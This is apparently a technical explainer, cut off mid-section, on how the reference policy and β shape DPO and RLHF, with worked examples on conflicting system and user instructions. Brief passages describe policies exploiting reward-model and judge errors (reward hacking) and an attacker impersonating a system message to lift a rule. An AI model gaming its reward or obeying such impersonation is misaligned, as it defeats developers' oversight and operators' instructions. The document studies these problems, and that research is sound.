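# How conflicting prompts and the choice of reference policy affect preference-based alignment

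## The reference policy and the ways in which prompts conflict

Preference-based alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Chatbot developers usually first train a model to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it on example answers to prompts (supervised fine-tuning), and then train it on pairs of responses with the better one labeled. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, because it defines a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Most methods also keep a second model, the reference policy, and measure how far the policy has moved from it. The reference policy is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training began.

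Suppose the operator of an application writes a system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words) telling the model to answer only in French. A user then asks for a blog post in English about a trip to Japan. *Who is In Charge?* (2025), a study of how models handle such conflicts, uses almost exactly this prompt. Two possible responses are a post in French and the same post in English. If a labeller marks the French post as better, the prompt, the two responses and the label together make a preference pair.

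### From comparisons to a reward

A label only ranks two responses, while training needs a quantity to increase. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), the reward, and that the chance of a labeller picking one response over another depends only on the gap between their scores:

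$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, given the prompt. σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the two responses' scores gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt leaves the gaps unchanged, so the predictions stay the same.

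In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers fit a separate network, the reward model $r$, to the labels. They choose the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

### The regularised objective

The next step is to change the policy so that it earns a high reward without moving far from the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the standard form of this objective:

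$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, *D* is the collection of prompts, and 𝔼 is an average over prompts and the policy's responses. KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. If the policy gives a response ten times the probability that the reference does, each occurrence of that response enters the average as log 10, or about 2.3. β is the penalty per unit of KL divergence, so a large β keeps the policy close to the reference.

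This problem has an exact solution, separately for each prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best policy, π*, multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(*x*) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the French and English case, suppose the two posts are the only possible responses, the reference gives the French post a probability of 20%, and the French post's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the best policy gives the French post a probability of 40%. With β = 0.5 it gives 65%, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero whatever its reward, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, explains.

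### The DPO loss and the two margins

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the solution also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Computing Z(*x*) is hopeless in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the Z terms cancel. The result is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model:

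$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(u(y_w) - u(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad u(y) = \beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here *u*(*y*) is the reward that the policy implies for a response, without the Z term. The subscript θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the policy, and the average runs over the preference pairs. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, regroup the terms in a way that makes the role of the reference easier to see. The policy margin, Δ_θ, is the log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy. The reference margin, Δ_ref, is the same difference under the reference. The loss on one pair is then

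$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

When the reference is a copy of the starting model, the policy and reference margins are equal at the first step, so every pair has the same weight. As the policy margin for a pair rises above the reference margin, that pair's weight shrinks, and β determines how soon. With β = 1, the fitted preference probability reaches 73% when the policy margin exceeds the reference margin by 1. With β = 0.1, reaching 73% requires a difference of 10, so the policy moves further from the reference before the weight becomes small. This shrinking weight restrains the policy even though the loss has no explicit KL term.

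The loss does not require the policy margin itself to be positive. On a pessimistic pair, where the reference gives the rejected response the higher probability, the policy can beat the reference margin and still favour the rejected response. Such pairs are common. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports that two fine-tuned starting models each gave the preferred response the higher probability on only about 44% of the validation pairs in UltraFeedback, a public set of about 64,000 instructions with pairs of responses that GPT-4 scored. Yuan and colleagues tried a reference that had already gone through preference training, and about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs were still pessimistic. Length probably explains part of this, since the probability of a whole response shrinks with every added word and model judges tend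 to favour long answers. To correct for that bias, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced what became the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score. It estimates how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, would pick a model's answer over GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 fixed instructions if both answers had the same length.

### What the reference is for

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early use of RLHF on language models, gave several reasons for the KL penalty. The penalty keeps responses varied and keeps the policy among the responses for which the reward model's scores are valid. In the paper's style tasks, where labellers judged only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic. Later work has focused mostly on the validity of the scores. A reward model is fit to limited data and has errors.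 The standard argument, given in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a policy that maximises only the learned reward may exploit those errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a large reward model in place of human labellers. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward it was trained to maximize kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the finding to DPO and similar methods, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent the problem.

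The penalty limits drift by construction, but it is much less certain that it prevents exploitation any better than a shorter training run would. Gao and colleagues found that policies at the same distance from the starting policy earned the same true score whatever the penalty. In their setup the penalty worked like stopping the training early, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to their settings. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 against a judge model that gives its verdicts without reasoning first, and the policies exploited the judge to a similar degree at every weight. Some developers now leave the penalty out of reinforcement learning altogether, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the teams behind GLM-4.5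 and Olmo as examples.

How much drift is safe also depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rule from an idealised model and test it using a reward model as the labeller. If the developer allows a drift of *K*, measured as KL divergence, and has *M* comparisons, the attainable gain grows roughly with the square root of *K* or of log *M*, whichever is smaller. Under this rule, *K* should grow like log *M*, so ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of drift.

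Developers use the fine-tuned starting model as the reference because of the same worry about where the reward is trustworthy. In the standard pipeline, labellers compare responses written by that model, so the labels carry information about its usual output and little about anything else. Developers who reuse a public dataset may not have the model that wrote the responses, so Rafailov and colleagues train a stand-in reference on the preferred responses. Liu and colleagues identify a drawback of the usual choice, which is that the reference is the model that training is meant to improve, so a penalty for departing from it can limit the improvement.

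### Conflicting prompts, adversarial prompts and contradictory labels

Researchers speak of conflict in preference training where they mean quite different things, and a result about one says little about the others.

A conflicting prompt, such as the French and English one, contains instructions that cannot all be followed. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li et al., 2025) built 1,200 such prompts from 100 everyday writing tasks and six pairs of incompatible demands, including English against French, capitals against lower case, and at least 300 words against fewer than 50. Developers try to settle these conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks message sources by priority. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), a training dataset from OpenAI, states the rule formally. The system message ranks first, followed by the application developer's message, the user's message, and the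 output of tools such as a search engine. The rule starts with all possible responses and keeps those that satisfy the system message. Each lower source then narrows the set further, unless nothing would remain, in which case its conflicting instructions are dropped. For the trip to Japan, the result is a blog post in French, which keeps the user's topic but not the user's choice of language. The rule gives no answer when both demands come from the same source, such as a user who asks for only French and only English in one message.

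An adversarial prompt is written to make the model break a rule. Guo and colleagues observe that lower-priority messages can conflict with higher-priority ones maliciously or inadvertently. The conflict in the French and English prompt seems inadvertent, since the user may never have seen the system message. An attacker would more likely paste in a fake system message that lifts the French rule, which Guo and colleagues test as "impersonation". An adversarial prompt also need not contain two conflicting instructions, since it may be a single disguised request for something the model learned in training to refuse.

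Contradictory labels are a property of the training data and can occur even when the prompt is clear. Given the same two responses, one labeller may prefer the French post and another the English one. Some disagreement is unavoidable. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four responses, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with hired labellers less often, 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. The Bradley-Terry model converts disagreement into a smaller reward gap. A 60–40 split gives a gap of about 0.4, and an even split gives zero, in which case the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds. The same split gives the same gap whether the labellers are unsure or form two camps with firm, opposite views. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the weaknesses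 of conventional DPO, which assumes uniform preferences and so tends to favour the majority.

Preference labels can be entirely consistent even when the prompt contains conflicting instructions. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) always mark the response that follows the system message as preferred and the one that follows the user as rejected. Without a rule like this, labellers who read the French and English prompt would probably disagree about whether to side with the operator or the user, so their labels would conflict too.

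### One β for prompts of every kind

Standard DPO uses a single β for the whole training run, but the reference probabilities π_ref(*y* | *x*) depend on the prompt. The reference margin therefore changes from prompt to prompt, and the effect of the pull changes with it. The transcripts in *Who is In Charge?* give an idea of how large these changes can be. When the system message specified French and the user asked for English, the model followed the hierarchy and wrote a long post in French. When the languages were swapped, it again began in French, against the system message, and drifted into English only later. These are single responses and may be untypical. Geng and colleagues raise the possibility that models have the opposite habit and favor English whichever language has priority.

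If the reference were a model that habitually answers in French, the pull toward it would protect the correct behaviour from occasional wrong labels when the system message demands French. But the same pull, at the same β, would make it harder for the policy to learn from correct labels when the system message demands English. Yuan and colleagues similarly argue that, for preference pairs in general, the reference is a useful guide only where it agrees with the label.

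Reinforcement learning on tasks with an automatic checker shows a similar pattern, though without preference pairs or conflicting prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes one setting where wrong answers could also pass the checker. Raising β to 0.3 there cut accuracy from 98% to 82%, because training with a weaker pull toward the starting model reached a better mix of accepted answers than that model had. The stronger pull would have helped if the starting model's mix had been the better one. A developer who lowers β to free the policy on one type of prompt also loosens it on all the others, including those where staying close to the reference was better.

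## What the mathematics predicts

Taking the logarithm of the regularised objective's exact solution for the preferred and the rejected response, and subtracting one from the other, gives a simple relation between margins:

$$\Delta^* = \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

The optimal policy's margin, Δ*, equals the reference margin plus a second term, the reward gap divided by β. The labels affect only the second term. On a pessimistic pair the reference margin is negative, so the optimal policy ranks the pair correctly only if the second term outweighs it. This happens when β is smaller than the reward gap divided by the size of the reference margin.

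### A worked example

Suppose the languages in the French and English prompt are swapped, so that the system message demands English and the user asks for French. Suppose also that the two posts are the only possible responses, and that the reference policy gives the correct English post a probability of 0.1 and the French post 0.9. The reference margin is then log(0.1/0.9), or −2.197. Finally, suppose the reward gap in favour of the English post is 0.5, so labellers choose it 62% of the time.

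With β = 0.5, the reward gap adds 1 to the margin, raising it to −1.197, and the optimal policy gives the English post a probability of 0.23. This is an improvement on the reference, but the policy still writes in the wrong language about three times out of four. With β = 0.1, the reward gap adds 5 and the probability is 0.94. The two posts are equally likely when β is 0.5/2.197, or about 0.23. On a prompt where the reference is neutral between the two posts, the same labels at β = 0.5 give the right post a probability of 0.73.

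A weaker pull looks better in all these cases because the labels are right. The last two columns below reverse the reward gap, so labellers choose the wrong response 62% of the time.

| Reference's probability for the right response | Labels right, β = 0.5 | Labels right, β = 0.1 | Labels wrong, β = 0.5 | Labels wrong, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
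| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.06 |

If the reference gives the right response a probability of 0.9 and the labels are wrong, the optimal policy gives it 0.77 with β = 0.5 and 0.06 with β = 0.1. The break-even β is again 0.23. Below that value, labels can reverse the reference's preference as easily when they are wrong as when they are correct.

### A training signal that fades

The margin identity describes where training would end if it ran to the optimum. Yuan and colleagues look at what happens on the way. The derivative of the DPO loss on one pair with respect to the policy margin is −β*w*, where

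$$w = \sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

is the pair's weight, which starts at 0.5. In their example β is 1, the reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1. The policy has beaten the reference by 2, so the weight is down to about 0.12, although the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction". A loss of the same form without the reference margin would give the pair a weight of 0.73.

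The loss on this pair has meanwhile fallen from 0.69 to 0.13, so a developer who watches only the loss would think the pair was nearly learned. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They show that as β becomes very large, the loss divided by β approaches max(0, Δ_ref − Δ_θ), which is zero as soon as the policy margin reaches the reference margin, even if both are negative.

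How much the fading matters depends on β times the size of the reference margin. For simplicity, suppose that each pair's margin moves independently, at a speed proportional to its gradient. At β = 1, a pair that starts at −3 takes 5.6 times as long to reach zero under DPO as under the loss without a reference. At β = 0.1, it takes only 1.2 times as long. But real margins can be much larger than 3, because they add up over every word of a long response. Yang and colleagues found that reference margins had a standard deviation of about 47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, on a version of UltraFeedback. By the same calculation, a pair that starts at −47 takes about 20 times as long under DPO, even at β = 0.1.

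The weight never reaches zero, though, and a label in favour of the preferred response always pushes the policy margin up. If all the labels agree, the loss has no minimum in the region where the policy margin is above the reference margin but still negative. Yang and colleagues describe policies as trapped in this region, but when the labels agree, a policy is only slowed there and would get out with enough training. A developer who trains for one pass over the data may be unable to tell a slowed policy from a trapped one.

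### When DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

Yang and colleagues also make a stronger claim. DPO and RLHF, they argue, optimise equivalent objectives if and only if every pair in the data satisfies

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}} > -\frac{r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

By the margin identity, this condition is equivalent to Δ* being positive for every pair, which means RLHF's optimal policy ranks every pair correctly. The running example meets the condition at β = 0.1 but fails it at β = 0.5. Yang and colleagues say that when a pair fails the condition, RLHF settles at a negative margin while DPO keeps increasing the margin, so the two methods have different optimization targets.

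Whether this is right depends on the labels. Suppose first that many labellers judge the pair and a share *p* of them choose $y_w$. Writing *z* for β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref), the expected DPO loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-z)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to *z* is σ(*z*) − *p*, so the loss is lowest where σ(*z*) = *p*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, *p* is σ of the reward gap, so *z* equals the reward gap and the policy margin equals Δ_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. This is the RLHF optimum, and it holds whether Δ_ref is positive or negative. In the running example at β = 0.5, DPO with unlimited labels would also give the English post a probability of 0.23.

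If every label favours $y_w$, as is always the case when each pair has just one label, the derivative becomes σ(*z*) − 1. This is always negative, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and DPO has no finite optimum. RLHF with a finite reward gap has a finite optimum, so the two methods differ on every pair, including those that meet the condition.

Yang and colleagues mix these two cases in their proof. They assume labels in Bradley-Terry proportions when they show that the methods agree if the condition holds. To show that the methods disagree if it fails, they take the RLHF optimum, slightly raise its margin on a pair that violates the condition, and find that the DPO loss falls. That comparison counts only labels that favour the preferred response, and the loss would also fall on a pair that met the condition. If either assumption about the labels is used throughout, the condition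 does not affect whether the methods agree.

It does correctly identify the pairs on which the regularised objective itself favours the wrong ranking, but this applies to RLHF as much as to DPO. Yang and colleagues accept in an appendix that RLHF also ends up ranking the rejected response higher on such pairs. They regard this as the correct trade-off for RLHF's stated objective, and as something a developer can diagnose and fix by changing β.

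They estimate that 45.5% of pairs fail the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. The reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20 in their data, much smaller than the spread of the reference margins, so the estimate is close to the share of pessimistic pairs. That average also implies an average reward gap of 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers facing such a gap would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores were probably on a smaller scale than the model assumes, in which case the true share of failing pairs is lower.

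Preference datasets often have one label per pair, so they are closer to the one-sided case. A reward model fitted to such labels also tends to widen its score gaps without limit, though developers can clip or normalise the scores. In DPO, the margins stop growing when training stops or when similar pairs with opposite labels counteract the growth. The reference then influences the result mainly through the fading weights. Yuan et al. and Yang et al. each propose a method that keeps the training signal stronger on pessimistic pairs.

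### Prompts that the reference already handles well

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) divides prompts into good ones, on which the reference already equals an ideal policy, and bad ones, on which it is far from ideal. A developer would like training to improve the policy on the bad prompts and leave it unchanged on the good ones. The paper proves that DPO and a wide family of related losses cannot do both when they use one β for every prompt, under mild assumptions about the labelled responses. If the policy that minimises such a loss is closer to the ideal than the reference was on the bad prompts, it must be some distance from the ideal on the good ones.

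These losses depend on the policy only through its ratio to the reference. When the policy equals the reference, the DPO loss on a pair is log 2 whatever the labels are, and for almost any set of labels, some other policy has a lower loss. So training moves the policy away from the reference even where the reference was ideal.

Hu and colleagues' ideal policy reflects human preferences in proportion, so with a reward gap of 0.5 it would give the better response a probability of 0.62. On the bad prompt from the running example, where the reference gives that response 0.1, the margin identity implies that a β of 0.185 brings the optimal policy to 0.62. On a good prompt, where the reference already gives 0.62, the same β raises the probability to 0.96. The β that reaches the proportional ideal is the reward gap divided by the difference between the reward gap and the reference margin. This β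 is 1 for a neutral reference and 0.185 for the bad prompt, so no single value suits both.

Whether 0.96 counts as damage depends on what the developer wants. If people are split over which of two poems is better, a model that almost always writes the more popular one no longer reflects that split. But if the system message requires English, the ideal is English every time, and going from 0.62 to 0.96 is an improvement. Hu and colleagues assume an ideal policy that never gives any response a probability of exactly zero or one, and in the informal version of their theorem they state only that the distance is above zero. The theorem therefore matters more for open-ended prompts than for conflicts that a rule can settle.

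They also object to how the optimal policy changes with β. A large β keeps the policy at the reference, as it should. But as β approaches zero, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward instead of approaching the proportional ideal. Hu and colleagues design losses that avoid both problems by specifying the regularisation directly rather than deriving it from a reward.

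### Whether the optimum should depend on the reference

Li, Lan and Qi (2025) argue in *InSPO* that the best policy should not depend on the reference, because human preferences do not change when a developer picks a different starting model. They prove that it can depend on the reference under the objective they study, which rewards the policy with some increasing function of the probability that people prefer its response to one drawn from the reference.

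When preferences form a cycle, the best policy can depend on the reference. Suppose people usually prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A. The best policy writes C if the reference mostly writes A, but writes A if the reference mostly writes B. Li and colleagues remove this dependence by giving the policy the competing response as input. The best reply is then whichever response is most likely to beat that competitor. This choice is the same for every increasing function of the probability of winning, and the reference only determines how often each competitor appears.

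This argument is valid, but its objective differs from DPO's because it has no KL penalty, which is the source of Δ_ref in the margin identity. When preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and the increasing function is the log-odds, the policy is scored by the difference between the two responses' rewards. The response with the highest reward is then best against every competitor, so seeing the competitor doesn't help, as the last part of the theorem states.

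Li and colleagues put the penalty back when they turn to training. Their method replaces the usual DPO comparison with

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x, y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x, y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

so the policy reads the rejected response before scoring the preferred one, and the other way round. The reference is still in both denominators, and the optimum of this loss still shifts with it. After training, the model receives only the prompt, so the policy that users deal with is not quite the one in the theorem either. Li and colleagues report higher win rates when they add their change to several DPO-type losses. That suggests that seeing the other response during training is useful, but it does not show that the trained policy is independent of the reference.

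A defender of the KL penalty can also reply that the dependence is intended. The exact solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(*r*/β) as the evidence. When labels are few or unreliable, giving some weight to the starting model's behavior makes sense. The "labels wrong" columns of the table show the benefit when the starting model is right.

Evidence normally outweighs a Bayesian prior as data accumulate. The reference margin, however, keeps its full influence at a fixed β even with unlimited labels, because more labels make the estimate of the reward gap more accurate without making the gap larger. A developer who wants the margin's influence to fade has to lower β as the dataset grows. The rule from Aouad and colleagues similarly allows more drift as comparisons accumulate.

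### Responses that the reference almost never gives

The reference policy in the running example gave the right response 10% of the time. If it gave that response only once in a million times, the reference margin would be −13.8, and a reward gap of 0.5 could overcome it only if β were below 0.036. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would give the right response with a probability of about 0.00015. The right response to a conflicting prompt could well be this rare. For example, a developer might want the model to point out the conflict before answering, which the starting model might hardly ever do.

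In practice, a policy may also fail to reach its optimum on rare responses because the data contain so little information about them. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) analyse this in *The Importance of Online Data* as a problem of coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the policy might give. They compare offline methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set of pairs, with online RLHF, in which the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. In their analysis, the responses in the fixed dataset come from the reference policy.

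The counterexample has three responses, and the reference policy produces only the first two. DPO's policy implies a reward of β log(π_θ/π_ref) for each response. If this reward is 0.05 too low for both of the first two responses and β = 0.1, the error multiplies their probabilities by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. The remaining 39% goes to the third response, which appears in none of the comparisons. The DPO loss stays the same because both probabilities shrank by the same factor, which leaves the margin between their implied rewards unchanged. But the KL divergence from the reference is now infinite, because the policy gives positive probability to a response that the reference never produces.

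Song and colleagues prove that DPO is guaranteed to come close to the optimum only under global coverage. This condition means that no policy can make any response more than a fixed number of times as probable as the reference policy makes it. The guarantee weakens in proportion to that number. Language models rarely give a response zero probability, but they give most long responses probabilities so small that the number would be enormous and the guarantee worthless.

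Online RLHF requires less coverage from the reference policy. If the reward model's scores stay between −*R* and *R*, the best policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2*R*/β, because the penalty applies to responses the policy generates. The reference then has to cover only policies within that bound. However, Song and colleagues caution that a policy with a modest KL divergence can still make some rare response exponentially more likely than the reference does.

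Two other theoretical papers support the basic point. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), DPO with unlimited data fits the preference probabilities on responses the data cover, but its solution can be arbitrary on other responses. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the difference in coverage to explain why proximal policy optimisation, the usual algorithm for online RLHF, has done better than DPO when preference data lack variety.

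Song and colleagues tested a remedy called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty on new responses from the policy. Yuan and colleagues later gave the same name to an unrelated method. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, the KL divergence fell from 69 under DPO to 49, and the win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 44% to 50.5%. The fall in KL divergence is unsurprising, since the new term penalises it directly. The higher win rate is better evidence that DPO had drifted in unhelpful directions. HyPO still did worse than published results for proximal policy optimisation, so Song and colleagues suggest that coverage may not explain the whole difference.

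Shifting probability to responses outside the data is not always harmful. A neural network does not store a separate number for each response, so what it learns about one carries over to others with similar features. For example, three responses might have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, with the second halfway between the others in its features, and the reference policy might give each a probability of one third. Labellers compare only the first two and prefer the second. A model that extends the trend will infer a reward of 2 for the third. With β = 1, the optimal policy then gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The second response loses probability even though labellers preferred it, because the third is better.

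Song and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 shared features. The best response was missing from the data, and both DPO and online RLHF made it more likely while making the preferred responses in the data less likely. In a second simulation, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO also moved probability to responses outside the data, but regardless of their quality. Researchers call a drop in the preferred response's probability likelihood displacement. It can therefore be a good or a bad sign, depending on which responses become more likely instead.

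### One network for every prompt

The shared features in these simulations connect different responses to the same prompt. A language model also shares parameters across prompts, which the results above mostly leave out. The exact solution assumes that the policy can take any distribution on one prompt without changing its distribution on another.

In a real network, a training step on one pair changes the margins of others. For a small step of size η on pair *i*, the change in the margin of pair *j* is approximately

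$$\eta\,\beta\,w_i\,\big(\nabla_\theta \Delta_i \cdot \nabla_\theta \Delta_j\big)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of pair *i* and each ∇_θΔ lists how the margin responds to every parameter. The product in brackets is positive if the parameter changes that raise one margin also raise the other, and negative if they lower it.

Conflicting prompts are likely to produce negative products. Suppose one prompt has a system message that demands French and a user who asks for English, and another prompt swaps the two languages. The correct labels favour the French post on the first prompt and the English post on the second. A network that could not tell which instruction came from which source would process the two prompts as the same prompt with opposite labels, so each training step on one pair would undo a step on the other. If the two pairs were equally common, the loss would be lowest at the reference's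 odds for every value of β, so lowering β could not help.

This is a limiting case, because actual models distinguish message sources to some extent. The products can also be positive, when learning to follow the system message on one prompt helps on others. The theory does not predict the balance between positive and negative products for a particular model and dataset. It also does not predict whether conflicting prompts have unusually negative reference margins, and the measurements by Yuan and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues do not settle this because they come from UltraFeedback's general instructions.

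## Experiments that change the reference policy or the strength of its pull

Theory does not determine which β best balances freeing an actual model from a bad reference policy against protecting it from wrong labels. Liu and colleagues looked for that balance in experiments that varied first β and then the reference policy.

Liu and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters: a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned by the developers of the chat model Zephyr, and Tulu 2, which is built on Meta's Llama 2. The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, where each instruction has four answers from different models. The preferred response was the answer GPT-4 scored highest, and the rejected response was chosen at random from the other three. They trained for three passes over the data, kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on validation pairs, and measured quality with the length-controlled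 AlpacaEval 2 score.

### The strength of the pull

In the first set of runs, the reference was the usual frozen copy of the starting model. For each β, the table gives the AlpacaEval 2 score and the share of validation pairs on which the trained policy gave the preferred response the higher probability.

| β | Mistral, score | Mistral, pairs ranked correctly | Tulu 2, score | Tulu 2, pairs ranked correctly |
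|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.57 | 43.5% | 8.50 | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 49.5% | 9.38 | 46.2% |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 51.3% | 9.96 | 48.3% |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 54.4% | 10.46 | 53.6% |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 | 60.5% |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 70.4% | degenerate | 68.0% |

The Zephyr and Tulu 2 teams had both used β = 0.1 for their own DPO models. The two starting models, Mistral and Tulu 2, both did better at 0.02. Mistral peaked at 0.01, with more than double its untrained score, and got worse below that. Tulu 2 got worse below 0.02. At 0.01 it scored lower than it had untrained, and at 0.005 its output was so broken that Liu and colleagues gave no score. A third model, Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, also did best at 0.02, rising from 4.82 to 5.89, and degenerated at 0.001.

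The runs for each model share the same data, starting point and training recipe, so differences between them come from either β or chance. AlpacaEval 2 has only about 800 instructions, and if each were a plain win or loss, a score of 15 would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The difference between 16.06 and 16.25 is therefore too small to be meaningful, and Mistral's dip at 0.05 is probably noise. Tulu 2 gained only two points at its best setting. The collapse at very small β is stronger evidence, because some form of it appeared in all three models.

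The choice of checkpoint slightly complicates the comparison. The DPO loss depends on β, so the lowest validation loss may come at a different step for each value, and some of the apparent effect of β may come from stopping earlier or later. Gao and colleagues found the effects of β and early stopping hard to tell apart in RLHF.

The score is also an average over general instructions, so it could stay the same if a lower β helped on conflicting prompts and did equal harm on others. The sweep therefore cannot show whether different types of prompt need different values of β. Liu and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for larger models.

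### What goes wrong when the pull is weak

Liu and colleagues compared the trained Mistral models with the reference token by token to see why quality collapsed (a token is a word or part of a word). Training made most tokens somewhat less likely and a few enormously less likely. A smaller β produced more of these extreme changes. Liu and colleagues illustrate the scale with a drop of 10 in average log-probability, which makes a token about 22,000 times less likely.

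Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, the marker that ends a response lost the most probability. A model that rarely produces this marker keeps writing, and the average length of Mistral's answers rose by 75% at β = 0.01. The AlpacaEval 2 score corrects for length, so the longer answers should not explain the gain in quality. The increase in length suggests, however, that the policy learned to prefer longer answers along with whatever else the labels contained.

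The DPO loss does little to prevent such changes, because it uses only the total log-probability of each response. Lowering the log-probability of one token by 10 can ruin the text, while a reader may not notice a drop of 0.1 on each of a hundred tokens, yet both lower the total by 10.

### How rarely DPO reverses the reference's order

As the margin identity predicts, the policies ranked more pairs correctly as β fell. The ranking columns also show that a policy can often improve on the reference margin without ranking the pair correctly. At β = 0.1, Mistral's policy had a larger margin than the reference on 72% of validation pairs but ranked only 49.5% of them correctly.

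Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how ranking accuracy changes during DPO training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's published human comparisons of chatbot answers, using three random seeds for each model. In one Pythia run, they tracked 1,000 training pairs. When validation loss was lowest, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen steadily until then, mostly because the policy widened its margin on pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

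They also derive how low the loss on a pair must go before the policy ranks it correctly:

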